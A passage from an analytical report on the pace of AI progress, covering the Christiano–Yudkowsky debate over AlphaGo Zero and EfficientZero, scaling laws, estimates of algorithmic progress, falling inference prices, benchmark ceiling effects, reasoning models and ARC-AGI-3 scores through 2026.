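3. This took about five years, so the program was 11 years ahead of trend.
4. At least two of those years came from running the program on better hardware. Ratings based on self-play also tend to exaggerate the gaps at the top. That left seven to nine years.

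He later added a note that his best guess was ten years, and agreed that this was a lot more than the five he had first suggested.

Christiano called the program AlphaZero, but the figure fits its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the ratings of DeepMind's programs, and the 2016 paper gives the rating of Crazy Stone, the best of the earlier ones:

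| Program | Date | Rating | Years of progress over the row above | Hardware used in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 2015 | 1,929 | – | 32 ordinary processors |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 6.1 | 176 graphics processors |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 3.0 | 48 Google AI chips |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 5.6 | 4 Google AI chips |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 1.6 | 4 Google AI chips |

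The gap of about 3,250 points confirms Christiano's figure, but it is measured from a 2015 program. The 16 years' worth of progress therefore took about two years instead of five, which puts AlphaGo Zero 14 years ahead of trend before deductions. Subtracting two to four years, as Christiano did, leaves it ten to twelve years ahead.

That is a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard if the whole series counts as one advance. If each version counts separately, the largest step is the first, at about six years.

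Hardware was important in that first step. With a single graphics processor, AlphaGo's rating was 2,181, about 250 points above Crazy Stone's. The version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, had 176 graphics processors and about 25 times as many ordinary processors, and its rating was almost 1,000 points higher. But DeepMind had given each rival program the best hardware that program could use, so part of AlphaGo's advantage was that it could use much more. The networks were also essential. Without them, AlphaGo's rating fell from 2,890 to 1,457, well below Crazy Stone's.

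Hardware explains less of the later gains, since AlphaGo Zero played on a single machine. Silver and colleagues found that a newer network design added over 600 points, and that merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. Each gain equals about three years of earlier progress. But training took a lot of computation, with AlphaGo Zero playing 29 million games against itself over 40 days, and Christiano's deduction for hardware covers only what was used in play.

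### Was the measure chosen in hindsight?

Christiano had first given his figures in "stones", the free moves that a weaker Go player receives as a handicap. Yudkowsky asked what the history of chess would look like measured in pawn handicaps. He worried that somebody had looked back through the record for a measure that made AlphaGo seem predictable.

Christiano replied that he was using "a stone" to mean a fixed difference of about 230 Elo points, and that the graph of earlier progress dated from 2014. So nobody had drawn the old trend with AlphaGo in mind, and Yudkowsky himself thought Elo was the obvious measure.

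Yudkowsky also doubted that the earlier programs were as good as their official ranks, which they might have earned in unusually fast games. *Computer Go*, a history of these programs, offers some support for this, recording that Zen reached the strong amateur rank of 5 dan in 2011 by playing at 15 seconds a move.

Handicap games against professionals are a separate check. In 2010 a program won with a seven-stone handicap. In 2012 Zen beat a top-ranked professional with four stones, and Crazy Stone did the same against another in 2013. These games fit Christiano's rate of about a stone a year, though they are too few to establish a trend. At that rate, programs would have caught up with the best professionals in 2016 or 2017. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

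By this measure the famous victory was hardly early, although Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought beating any professional was at least a decade away. The ratings after that match are much more surprising. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players, a gain in 19 months that would have taken over seven years at the earlier rate. Extending the trend would have predicted fairly well when programs would beat the champion, but would have greatly underestimated how strong they would be in 2017.

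Christiano's explanation is that very little money had gone into playing Go well, and that AlphaGo involved much more engineering than any earlier attempt. The new method had also started out worse than the old one, as he would expect. The best neural network for Go before AlphaGo won 11 percent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, while DeepMind's network won 85 percent. Both networks chose moves without looking ahead.

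### Chess and shogi

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes chess as the most widely studied problem in the history of AI. It reports that chess programs improved steadily for two decades after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. The leading programs of 2016 were still built much like Deep Blue. They searched very fast and judged positions by rules that experts had refined by hand.

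AlphaZero replaced those rules with a neural network trained by self-play. DeepMind used the same algorithm for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess whose best programs had only recently beaten human champions. It then played 100 games against a champion program in both chess and shogi. The last column converts the results into Elo points:

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Implied lead |
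|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 100 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 400 |

DeepMind's first version led its best rival in Go by about 1,200 points. AlphaZero used a much stronger method but gained far less in chess. A 100-point lead would be ten years of progress only if chess programs had been gaining 10 points a year, which seems too slow because it would put Stockfish only about 200 points above Deep Blue after two decades. The Stockfish in the match was also the 2016 champion, so it was already about a year old.

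Asked by Christiano what the chess graph looked like, Yudkowsky guessed that it steepened a little at Deep Blue, levelled off and then jumped with DeepMind's programs, though he had no strong opinion and didn't remember anyone being surprised by the trend. The account of steady progress after 1997 doesn't fit the levelling off, and AlphaZero's modest lead is weak support for a jump. Stockfish later adopted a neural network to judge positions, but in 2021 Christiano didn't know how much such networks had helped, because the yearly ratings he was using included only an early version. No known step in chess performance was nearly as large as the one in Go.

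The gains in the three games fit what Christiano would predict, with the smallest gain in the game people had worked on hardest. But the games also differ in other ways. Strong chess players draw most of their games, which compresses the ratings at the top, so 100 rating points in chess may represent more improvement than 100 in Go. Go also suits neural networks unusually well, because a pattern of stones means much the same thing anywhere on the board.

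There may also be a deeper reason. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that Go is so subtle that nobody had managed to write good rules by hand for judging positions. If so, hiring ten times as many people to write such rules might have achieved very little. The method that worked needed deep neural networks that researchers had recently developed for recognising images, so AlphaGo's main advantage, like AlphaFold's, came from a larger field.

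### EfficientZero

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over EfficientZero, the program that learned Atari games from two hours of play. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, built it from DeepMind's MuZero, which learns its own model of a game and uses the model to look ahead. They made three changes:

1. EfficientZero compares the situation its model predicted with the one that actually follows. This gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step, where MuZero relied mainly on the score and its own estimates.
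2. It predicts the total reward over the next several steps instead of the reward at each one. In the game Pong, it is easy to see that a player will miss the ball but hard to say exactly when.
3. Recorded games show how the program played before it improved, so EfficientZero uses its model to correct what it learns from them.

On the median game, EfficientZero scored 109 percent of the human level, compared with about 41 percent for the best earlier method. (Ye and colleagues give 116 percent in the conference version.) The first change closely resembles SPR, an academic method from 2020 that didn't look ahead. EfficientZero therefore largely combined two existing approaches.

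Yudkowsky thought score comparisons were a poor measure of the size of the advance. He wanted to know how much more play the previous best method would need to catch up, and Christiano agreed that this was the natural unit. Ye and colleagues hadn't run that test, but the writer Gwern guessed that the more efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as much play.

Yudkowsky initially thought the result falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI. It came from the line of research he considered most important for reaching AGI, and he believed DeepMind had put substantial effort into that research. He argued that Christiano had to either deny the jump was large or excuse it by saying nobody had been trying.

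Christiano accepted that the gain was probably at least fourfold but thought it fairly ordinary for this benchmark. He guessed that the best methods had improved fourfold and then twofold in the two previous years. At that average pace, a fourfold gain takes about 16 months, so EfficientZero would be only four months ahead of trend. Even a tenfold gain would put it little more than a year ahead.

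SPR, not MuZero, had held the record for learning from so little play, and it came from a much smaller academic group. Christiano thought that simply combining the two methods would have beaten the record, and that academics hadn't done so because MuZero was hard to rebuild. His surprise therefore depended on how hard DeepMind had tried, which neither he nor Yudkowsky knew.

### When does neglect become an excuse?

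Neglect is a reasonable explanation for the performance jumps of both EfficientZero and AlphaGo. But if people can use it to explain any jump after the fact, or redraw the field's boundary after the fact, no result could count against the theory.

When Christiano explains a jump by saying the problem was neglected, he defends his claim that jumps are rare in crowded fields but weakens his claim that many people work on valuable problems, unless the problem had little value. Richard Ngo made this point about EfficientZero. DeepMind believed that learning from little data was important for AGI, so if it had neglected the problem, companies might not work on everything that leads to AGI.

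Christiano answered that learning Atari games in two hours had almost no economic value and wasn't an interesting test even of learning from little data. Ngo asked why DeepMind had then put so much work into Atari. Christiano said those projects had other aims and Atari was a shrinking part of DeepMind's work. His defence is plausible, but he judged the benchmark's importance after seeing the jump.

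Forecasters could avoid this by recording, before they see a result, the facts that Christiano's estimate of a jump's probability depends on. The most useful would be the number of effective researchers who tried to improve the measure over the previous two years, counted separately for each group. For EfficientZero, this means people working on programs that learn Atari from little play, not everyone at DeepMind. Companies keep some of this work secret, so forecasters would have to estimate part of the count from publications and computing budgets. They would also need to decide in advance how large a gain counts as a jump, and to include the many benchmarks on which nothing dramatic happens.

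Suppose they chose 100 benchmarks. They might give each of the 50 with the least effort a 10 percent chance of a fourfold jump within a year, and each of the 50 with the most effort a 1 percent chance. If these estimates were right, about five benchmarks in the first group would jump, and probably none or one in the second. Five jumps in the second group would be strong evidence against Christiano's view, because a lack of effort couldn't explain them.

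## Does AI progress cost more as the industry grows?

Companies improve language models partly by training them with more computation, and researchers can estimate in advance how much improvement it will buy. They use scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's error to the computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) used to train it. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and others at DeepMind, who published results from more than 400 models in 2022. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 of those results:

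error = 1.82 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.366

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The error measures how badly the model predicts the next token. More training can't remove the 1.82, because some of what people write is unpredictable. The rest is the reducible error, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer can use a given amount of computation to train a larger model or to train on more data. If the developer always chooses the best combination, the refitted formula implies that the reducible error falls in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.18. The original 2022 figures imply a power of about −0.15. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports −0.09 for much smaller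 models trained on different data.

| Source of the formula | Power | Computation needed to halve the reducible error |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and others, 2022 | −0.155 | 88 times as much |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | −0.178 | 49 times as much |
| Gundlach and colleagues | −0.093 | 1,700 times as much |

The next halving multiplies the cost by the same factor again. On the refitted formula, a model trained with 10^21 operations has an error of about 2.31. A hundred times as much computation lowers the error to 2.03, and another hundredfold increase lowers it only to 1.91. (The last figure extends the formula well beyond the models that Hoffmann and others trained.)

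### Why small falls in error matter

The error is on a logarithmic scale, so a small reduction can be a large improvement. A fall from 2.03 to 1.91 means the model typically gives the correct next token about 13 percent more probability. These improvements multiply over a passage of 100 tokens, so the model gives the whole passage more than 100,000 times as much probability as before.

Many useful tasks also require a model to get a lot of steps right in a row. In the earlier example of a 100-step job, cutting the error rate per step from 2 percent to 1 percent raises the share of finished jobs from 13 to 37 percent.

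To compare error with usefulness, we need a measure of what models can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, combines the results of many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They give each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

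score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. As capability rises, the score levels off below 100 percent, but estimated capability (C) can keep rising because harder tests still distinguish between the best models. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and estimated C at 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with different units.

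Capability also predicted fairly well the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Models with one more unit of capability could complete tasks about 40 times as long. Within a family of similarly built models, a hundredfold increase in training computation added about 0.8 units. Together, these results imply that a hundredfold increase in computation lets a model complete tasks about 17 times as long, although the estimate ranges from 8 to 30 times depending on the family. The same increase lowered the total error by only 6 to 12 percent in the example above.

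### Inputs and outputs since 2024

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, give growth rates for the main inputs over the past decade. Epoch AI's figures put the growth of the ECI at about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. If the decade's trends in inputs continued, the changes over two years would be:

| Quantity | Change per year | Change over two years |
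|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar of hardware | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Investment in computing hardware | 2.5-fold | 6.3-fold |
| Computation in the largest training runs | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| ECI | 14 to 15 points | 28 to 30 points |

On these figures, each additional ECI point takes about 10 percent more training computation than the last. Returns are diminishing if every point is equally valuable. But if the length of the tasks models can do keeps doubling as the index rises steadily, later points may be worth far more than earlier ones.

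Ho and colleagues also found that growth in the index sped up, with the best models' capability rising by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards. The change came several months before the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They think those models probably explain why progress after September 2024 ran slightly ahead of the earlier trend. Anson Ho adds in an Epoch AI newsletter article, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training computation. The training computation needed for each point may therefore even have fallen for a time.

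This evidence is weaker than it looks because the training figures leave out the large amount of computation that reasoning models use while answering. The test for a change of pace is also unreliable. When Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected acceleration 38 percent of the time.

The comparison is even harder for 2026 because there are no public estimates of the computation used to train that year's closed frontier models. Companies don't publish consistent figures for research staff either. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, say only that frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. They add that these companies are spending more capital, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Much of that pays for data centres, which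 also serve customers, so we can't treat the total as research effort. Without better data, nobody can yet repeat for AI the calculation that Bloom and colleagues made for chips using firms' research budgets.

### Getting more from the same computation

Scaling laws describe what happens when the training method stays the same, but researchers keep improving the method. Algorithmic progress is the resulting fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If the computation needed falls sixfold in a year, matching the performance of a model that took $60 million of computation last year takes $10 million now.

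Ho and colleagues estimated the contribution of better methods to AI progress in two steps. They first used families of models built in the same way to work out how much capability rises with extra computation. They then subtracted that contribution from the rise in the best models' capability and attributed the rest to better methods. The best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year, of which about 0.3 units came from better methods. This is equivalent to a sixfold fall each year in the computation required to reach a given capability.

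The remaining 0.25 units required increasing computation about 4.5-fold each year. Without algorithmic progress, companies would have had to increase computation about 26-fold each year to keep the same pace. Algorithmic progress therefore offsets much of the diminishing return in scaling laws, but the size of that progress is very uncertain.

The estimates range widely. One of the most cited, from a 2024 study led by Ho, covers 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provide two others. Ho also gives a best guess in his newsletter article that takes several studies into account.

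| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | Initial training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The most capable models | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |
| Patel and Han, 2026 | Small experiments on methods and data from 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Ho's best guess | All training | 10-fold (probably 2 to 50) |

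### Why do the estimates differ so much?

Part of the difference is between the cost of building a leading model and the cost of catching up to it. Once one company has built a capable model, others can train smaller models on its outputs, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of that model's training computation. Distillation makes catching up much cheaper, but somebody must first pay to train the larger model. MIRI measured only how quickly the cost of catching up falls, not how quickly the cost of setting a new record does.

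MIRI's method also relies on very few models. For each level of capability, it fits a line to the models that reached that level with less computation than any before them, to estimate how fast the requirement fell. The estimated fall was about 30,000-fold a year at one level, based on six models, but only twofold at the next level up, based on two. The 16-fold estimate is the median across levels, and the 60-fold estimate is a weighted average.

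A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depended on two models built with unusually large amounts of computation. The author removed both, and the weighted average fell to 44× per year while the median stayed at 16×. The reader withdrew that objection but still thought the method overestimated progress, because newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests and reasoning models shift some of the computation from training to answering.

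Estimates of how much a new method improves on an old one also depend on the level of performance chosen as the target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that estimates for image recognition could vary about tenfold depending on the target's difficulty. An old method can reach an easy target with a bit more computation, so the new method seems to have saved little. For a difficult target, the old method might need an enormous amount of computation, so almost all the improvement seems to come from the new method.

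Ho and colleagues' range is also weakly supported, because they had enough data on only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. Two families give a yearly fall of four- or fivefold, but the third gives a twentyfold fall, and they found no strong reason to exclude it.

Patel and Han avoided some of these problems by training their own models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they combined that year's publicly known methods and public data, then compared how much computation each combination needed. Over the six years, better data reduced the computation needed 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Much of what is called "algorithmic progress" may therefore come from choosing better text to train on, which makes the name slightly misleading.

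The figure of 1.6-fold a year is probably too low for frontier models, because the study used small models, simple tests and only public methods. It also covered only the initial training, although many recent gains have come from later stages. But the result suggests one way progress could become harder. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering the same public copies of the web more carefully, and people can't keep doing that indefinitely.

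### Improvements that need scale

Gundlach and colleagues asked which inventions were responsible for algorithmic progress. They trained small versions of the Transformer and of the LSTM, the older design it largely replaced in language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, so a laboratory with a small budget would have gained much less by switching.

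They then extended these curves to the training budgets of 2023:

| Change | Reduction in computation at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352-fold |
| A better balance between parameters and data | 3.7-fold |
| All the other changes they included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two changes account for 88 percent of the total gain, measured in doublings. Most of the others each saved less than half of the computation, and their combined savings were smaller than their separate effects would suggest. For a small model trained with 10^16 operations, the total gain from all the changes could be only about 20-fold. Under Moore's law, chips improve about 32-fold in ten years, so better chips could have mattered more than better algorithms for someone on a small budget.

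If this is right, the apparently steady stream of discoveries is largely the delayed benefit of two changes, which companies obtained by spending more on computation. The measured rate of progress then depends on which method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large modern models that use a mixture-of-experts design. These models become 63 percent more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the second comparison shows no progress.

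The extrapolation is the weak point, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations and the 2023 budgets were around 10^22. A small error in the slope of either curve would greatly change the result. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the Transformer's gain at only 10- to 50-fold at large scale. Researchers have also spent far more time tuning Transformers than LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better. Genewein and colleagues instead attribute most efficiency gains to many small changes that add up.

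Still, the experiments give a plausible reason for research itself to become more expensive. If an idea helps only at large scale, a small test won't show that it works. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, a researcher who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 said that other ideas look good in small tests and then fail in large ones. In both cases, laboratories have to run bigger experiments to find out what works. This also makes it harder for a small group to overtake a large company, because the group may not be able to afford the experiment that would show its idea is better.

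### Cheaper answers, more expensive records

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined AI models' test scores with the prices that providers charged users to run them between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. But the cost of running the most capable models on the same tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and wrote much longer chains of reasoning.

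For example, suppose the best available model costs $100 to run through a test. A year later, a cheaper model could match its score for $10 to $20, while the new best model would cost $300 to $1,800. Both trends can continue as long as customers or investors will pay for the best result. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

*The Price of Progress* also separates improvements due to higher spending from other improvements. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, scores improved about half as fast at a fixed price as they did overall. Fixing the price made much less difference for competition mathematics and programming, possibly because models had improved at those tasks through extra training, which doesn't directly make them more expensive to run.

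Some of the fall in price comes from competition rather than better technology. To allow for this, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anybody can download and run, where profit margins are probably thin. After also adjusting for cheaper hardware, they found that prices fell about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Prices also fell much faster for high GPQA scores, at 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest.

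These prices measure the cost of using a model, not the cost of developing it. They could keep falling at the same yearly rate even if a company had to spend ten times as much on research to achieve each cut. But falling prices do show that the first company to set a new performance record pays the most, and that others can match it cheaply a year or two later.

### The argument from MMLU

People often cite slowing gains in test scores and growing spending as evidence that AI faces diminishing returns. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes this argument using MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The yearly gain on MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025, while research spending, by his figures, rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year. He takes this as a sign that each improvement costs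 more, as in conventional engineering.

The industry's gain on MMLU per billion dollars spent fell 22-fold, from 0.31 points to 0.014. This fall may overstate how much harder progress became, because MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 percent, and gains on a test with a ceiling shrink even when models improve at a constant rate.

Suppose the best model scores 44 percent and gains 16.1 points over the next year. Its odds of answering a question correctly (right answers divided by wrong ones) have then risen by a factor of about 1.9. In the formula behind the ECI, steady growth in capability multiplies these odds by the same factor every year:

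| Year | Odds of a right answer | Score | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 44.0 | – |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60.1 | 16.1 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 74.3 | 14.2 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 84.7 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 91.4 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 20.3 | 95.3 | 3.9 |

The gain in the fifth year is 3.9 points, very close to El Louadi's figure of 3.6, even though the model's progress never slowed. This result depends on the starting score. If the model had started at 30 percent, steady progress would have given 6 points in the fifth year, so a gain of 3.6 would indicate a real slowdown. But if some test questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, the effective ceiling is below 100 percent, and the last gains shrink even faster without any slowdown in progress.

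So we can't use MMLU to judge whether progress slowed, and we need measures that still have room to rise. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, the pace of progress roughly doubled after April 2024. They also cite a finding by the research group METR that the length of the tasks AI can complete had been doubling every 7 months and may have started doubling every 4 months in 2024. Gains on MMLU were shrinking during the same years.

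These measures don't show that progress became cheaper, because spending grew too. Using El Louadi's spending figures, we can compare progress per dollar at the start and end of the period on each measure:

| Measure of yearly progress | Change in progress per dollar |
|---|---|
| Points on MMLU | 22-fold fall |
| Units on Ho and colleagues' scale | about 2.5-fold fall |
| Doublings of task length | about 2.7-fold fall |
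| Minutes added to task length | rise |

The last row follows because, with a doubling time of 7 months, each year adds more than three times as many minutes as the year before, while spending grew by less than 50 percent a year.

El Louadi is therefore probably right that proportional gains have become more expensive, but most of the 22-fold fall comes from the test having a maximum score. The smaller falls are also rough estimates. His spending figures come largely from firms that track investment in companies, so they probably include much besides research, and the 2025 figure is a projection. The figures are also in dollars rather than effective researchers, so rising salaries for AI researchers would make the fall look larger than it was.

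Taken at face value, a 2.5-fold fall over about five years would mean that AI research productivity halved roughly every four years, compared with every ten years for chips. But the speed of the fall also depends on how fast effort grows, and AI companies have increased their spending much faster than chip makers did, so the comparison doesn't show that ideas are running out faster in AI.

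## Do new ideas still produce sudden gains in AI?

Rising costs don't rule out sudden gains from new ideas. The usual examples in recent AI are AlexNet in 2012, the Transformer in 2017 and the reasoning models that arrived in late 2024. Companies build reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led it to correct answers. AI grew enormously between 2012 and 2024, so if crowding makes sudden gains smaller, the later ideas should have produced smaller gains than the earlier ones.

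### From AlexNet to reasoning models

AlexNet competed in ImageNet, a yearly contest in recognising what photographs show. The winning program got 28.2 percent of the pictures wrong in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. AlexNet got 15.3 percent wrong in 2012. At the earlier rate of 2.4 points a year, that drop would have taken more than four years, so AlexNet was over three years ahead of trend. If errors had instead been falling by a steady percentage each year, it was about five years ahead. The 2013 winner got 11.7 percent wrong, so AlexNet's lead over other programs lasted a year at most.

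Three researchers built AlexNet using deep learning, a method that most of their field had given up on. Lu and colleagues write that it had been a minority research programme for decades. Many groups were working on image recognition but few were using deep networks, so AlexNet is a fairly good example of a little-explored approach overtaking an established one.

A team of eight mainstream AI researchers, working mostly at Google, developed the Transformer. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, it scored about 2 points higher than the best earlier system, a good but not shocking result. Its larger advantage appeared only as companies trained bigger models. Google published the design straight away, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later.

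Epoch AI finds that the best models without long reasoning improved by about 6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In September 2024, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and the higher-scoring one was about 4 points above that trend, or eight months ahead. The full version of o1, released in December, was 16 months ahead.

Rivals caught up in three to four months. The Chinese company DeepSeek passed the September models in January 2025, and Google passed o1 at the end of March.

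| Idea | Who found it | Gain | Time until rivals caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Three researchers using an unpopular method | 3 to 5 years ahead of trend | A year or less |
| Transformer, 2017 | Eight researchers, mostly at Google | 2 points on a translation test, much more at scale | Google published the design at once |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | OpenAI, already a leading company | 8 months ahead, then 16 | 3 to 4 months |

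This roughly matches Christiano's prediction, in his exchange with Yudkowsky, that surprises "out of left field" would become milder as the stakes rose. But three cases are too few to establish a trend, and counting in years makes the recent jump look small. To get ten years ahead of the old ECI trend, a model would have had to gain about 64 points at once. The best model of June 2026 was only 36 points above GPT-4.

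The size of the jump also depends on the test. On METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete, Epoch AI lists o1-preview at 22 minutes. A month later, Anthropic released a model without long reasoning that reached 30 minutes. Both figures are very uncertain, but they don't show a large jump.

ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles designed so that memorisation won't solve them, gives nearly the opposite result. The foundation behind the puzzles reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) that models without long reasoning still did poorly on them in March 2026, after years of training on more and more data. The breakthrough came with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which do reason at length. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that the gains from a technique level off, and that progress resumes when somebody finds a new one.

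But OpenAI's idea built on a 2022 discovery that language models do better when a prompt encourages them to reason in steps. Also in 2024, an entrant in the foundation's own competition reached 53.5 percent with a different method, giving the model a little extra training on each puzzle while solving it. When two methods solve the same problem within months of each other, the problem would probably have been solved soon without either of them.

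### Why did progress speed up in 2024?

The faster growth that followed the first reasoning models has mattered more than the initial jump. The best score in June 2026 was 162, nearly three years ahead of the old trend, which would have put it at about 144.

Epoch AI has dated the change in two ways. Its earlier analysis put the near-doubling of growth in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Reasoning models therefore seem not to have caused the speed-up, but the date is uncertain. The 90 percent range runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could be between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold.

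If there was a jump, the method also tends to put the date too early, because it fits two straight lines that have to meet. If scores jump in September, the second line can only get near the later scores by starting to climb before the jump.

GPT-4 makes the acceleration even harder to date, because it was so far ahead when it was released that the best score rose by only 0.3 points over the next year. Models without long reasoning then gained 11 points in the year to February 2025. So part of the apparent acceleration is progress resuming after a flat year, although some of these later models may have learned from reasoning models' outputs.

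Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight curves fit four measures of AI ability. On three of the measures, the best fit gave reasoning models a separate line, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. The fourth measure was WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

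The three measures that sped up depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning works best on such problems, and companies have concentrated on them, so the speed-up may be smaller in work that is harder to check.

Epoch AI can't separate the effect of a new method from the effect of more money, because within a few months companies began using more reinforcement learning, letting models write out longer reasoning, and using more computation on each answer. The method also gave companies something new to spend money on. If a company raises reinforcement learning from 1 percent to 50 percent of its training computation while doubling the total, it does a hundred times as much reinforcement learning as before.

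A company can do this only once. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, used about a tenth as much computation for reinforcement learning as for initial training. Epoch AI puts the ratio for xAI's Grok 4, released three months later, between a tenth and one. If these estimates are right, companies used up much of this easy growth quickly, and some of the acceleration could be temporary. But the ECI's growth hadn't slowed noticeably by June 2026.

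### From 0.5 to 62.7 percent in six months

The most dramatic recent gain was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games on a grid that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players have to work out the rules and the goal of each game by trial and error. People can solve all the games, but the best AI model scored about 0.5 percent at launch.

By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it remembers between moves. The ECI moved much less over the same months:

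| Model | Released in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 0.5% | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 0.4% | 158.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 161.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 161.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | – |

Epoch AI collected these index scores just before Astra came out. The two July models are half a point apart on the ECI, but one scored almost four times as high as the other on ARC-AGI-3.

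Some of the steepness comes from the scoring. *Schema* (2026) explains that later levels of a game count for more. It also explains that the penalty for extra moves is quadratic, so a model that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit. Suppose a game has six levels, weighted from 1 to 6. A model that finishes two levels, using three times as many moves as a person, scores 1.6 percent. A model that finishes all six, using 25 percent more moves than a person, scores 64 percent.

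Models tend to go quickly from not understanding a game to understanding it. ARC Prize found that once a model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The organization had expected models to keep wasting moves even after they could win.

OpenAI's models went from 0.4 to 7.8 percent between April and July, and then to 62.7 percent by September. The second gain was about seven times as large in points, but if the scores are converted to odds, as with MMLU in the previous section, each gain multiplied the odds by about 20. The conversion is rough because the score isn't a percentage of right answers, but it suggests that OpenAI's progress on the test was fairly steady from April. Progress was also extremely fast compared with the MMLU example, which needed only a 1.9-fold rise in the odds each year.

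### How much of it was memory?

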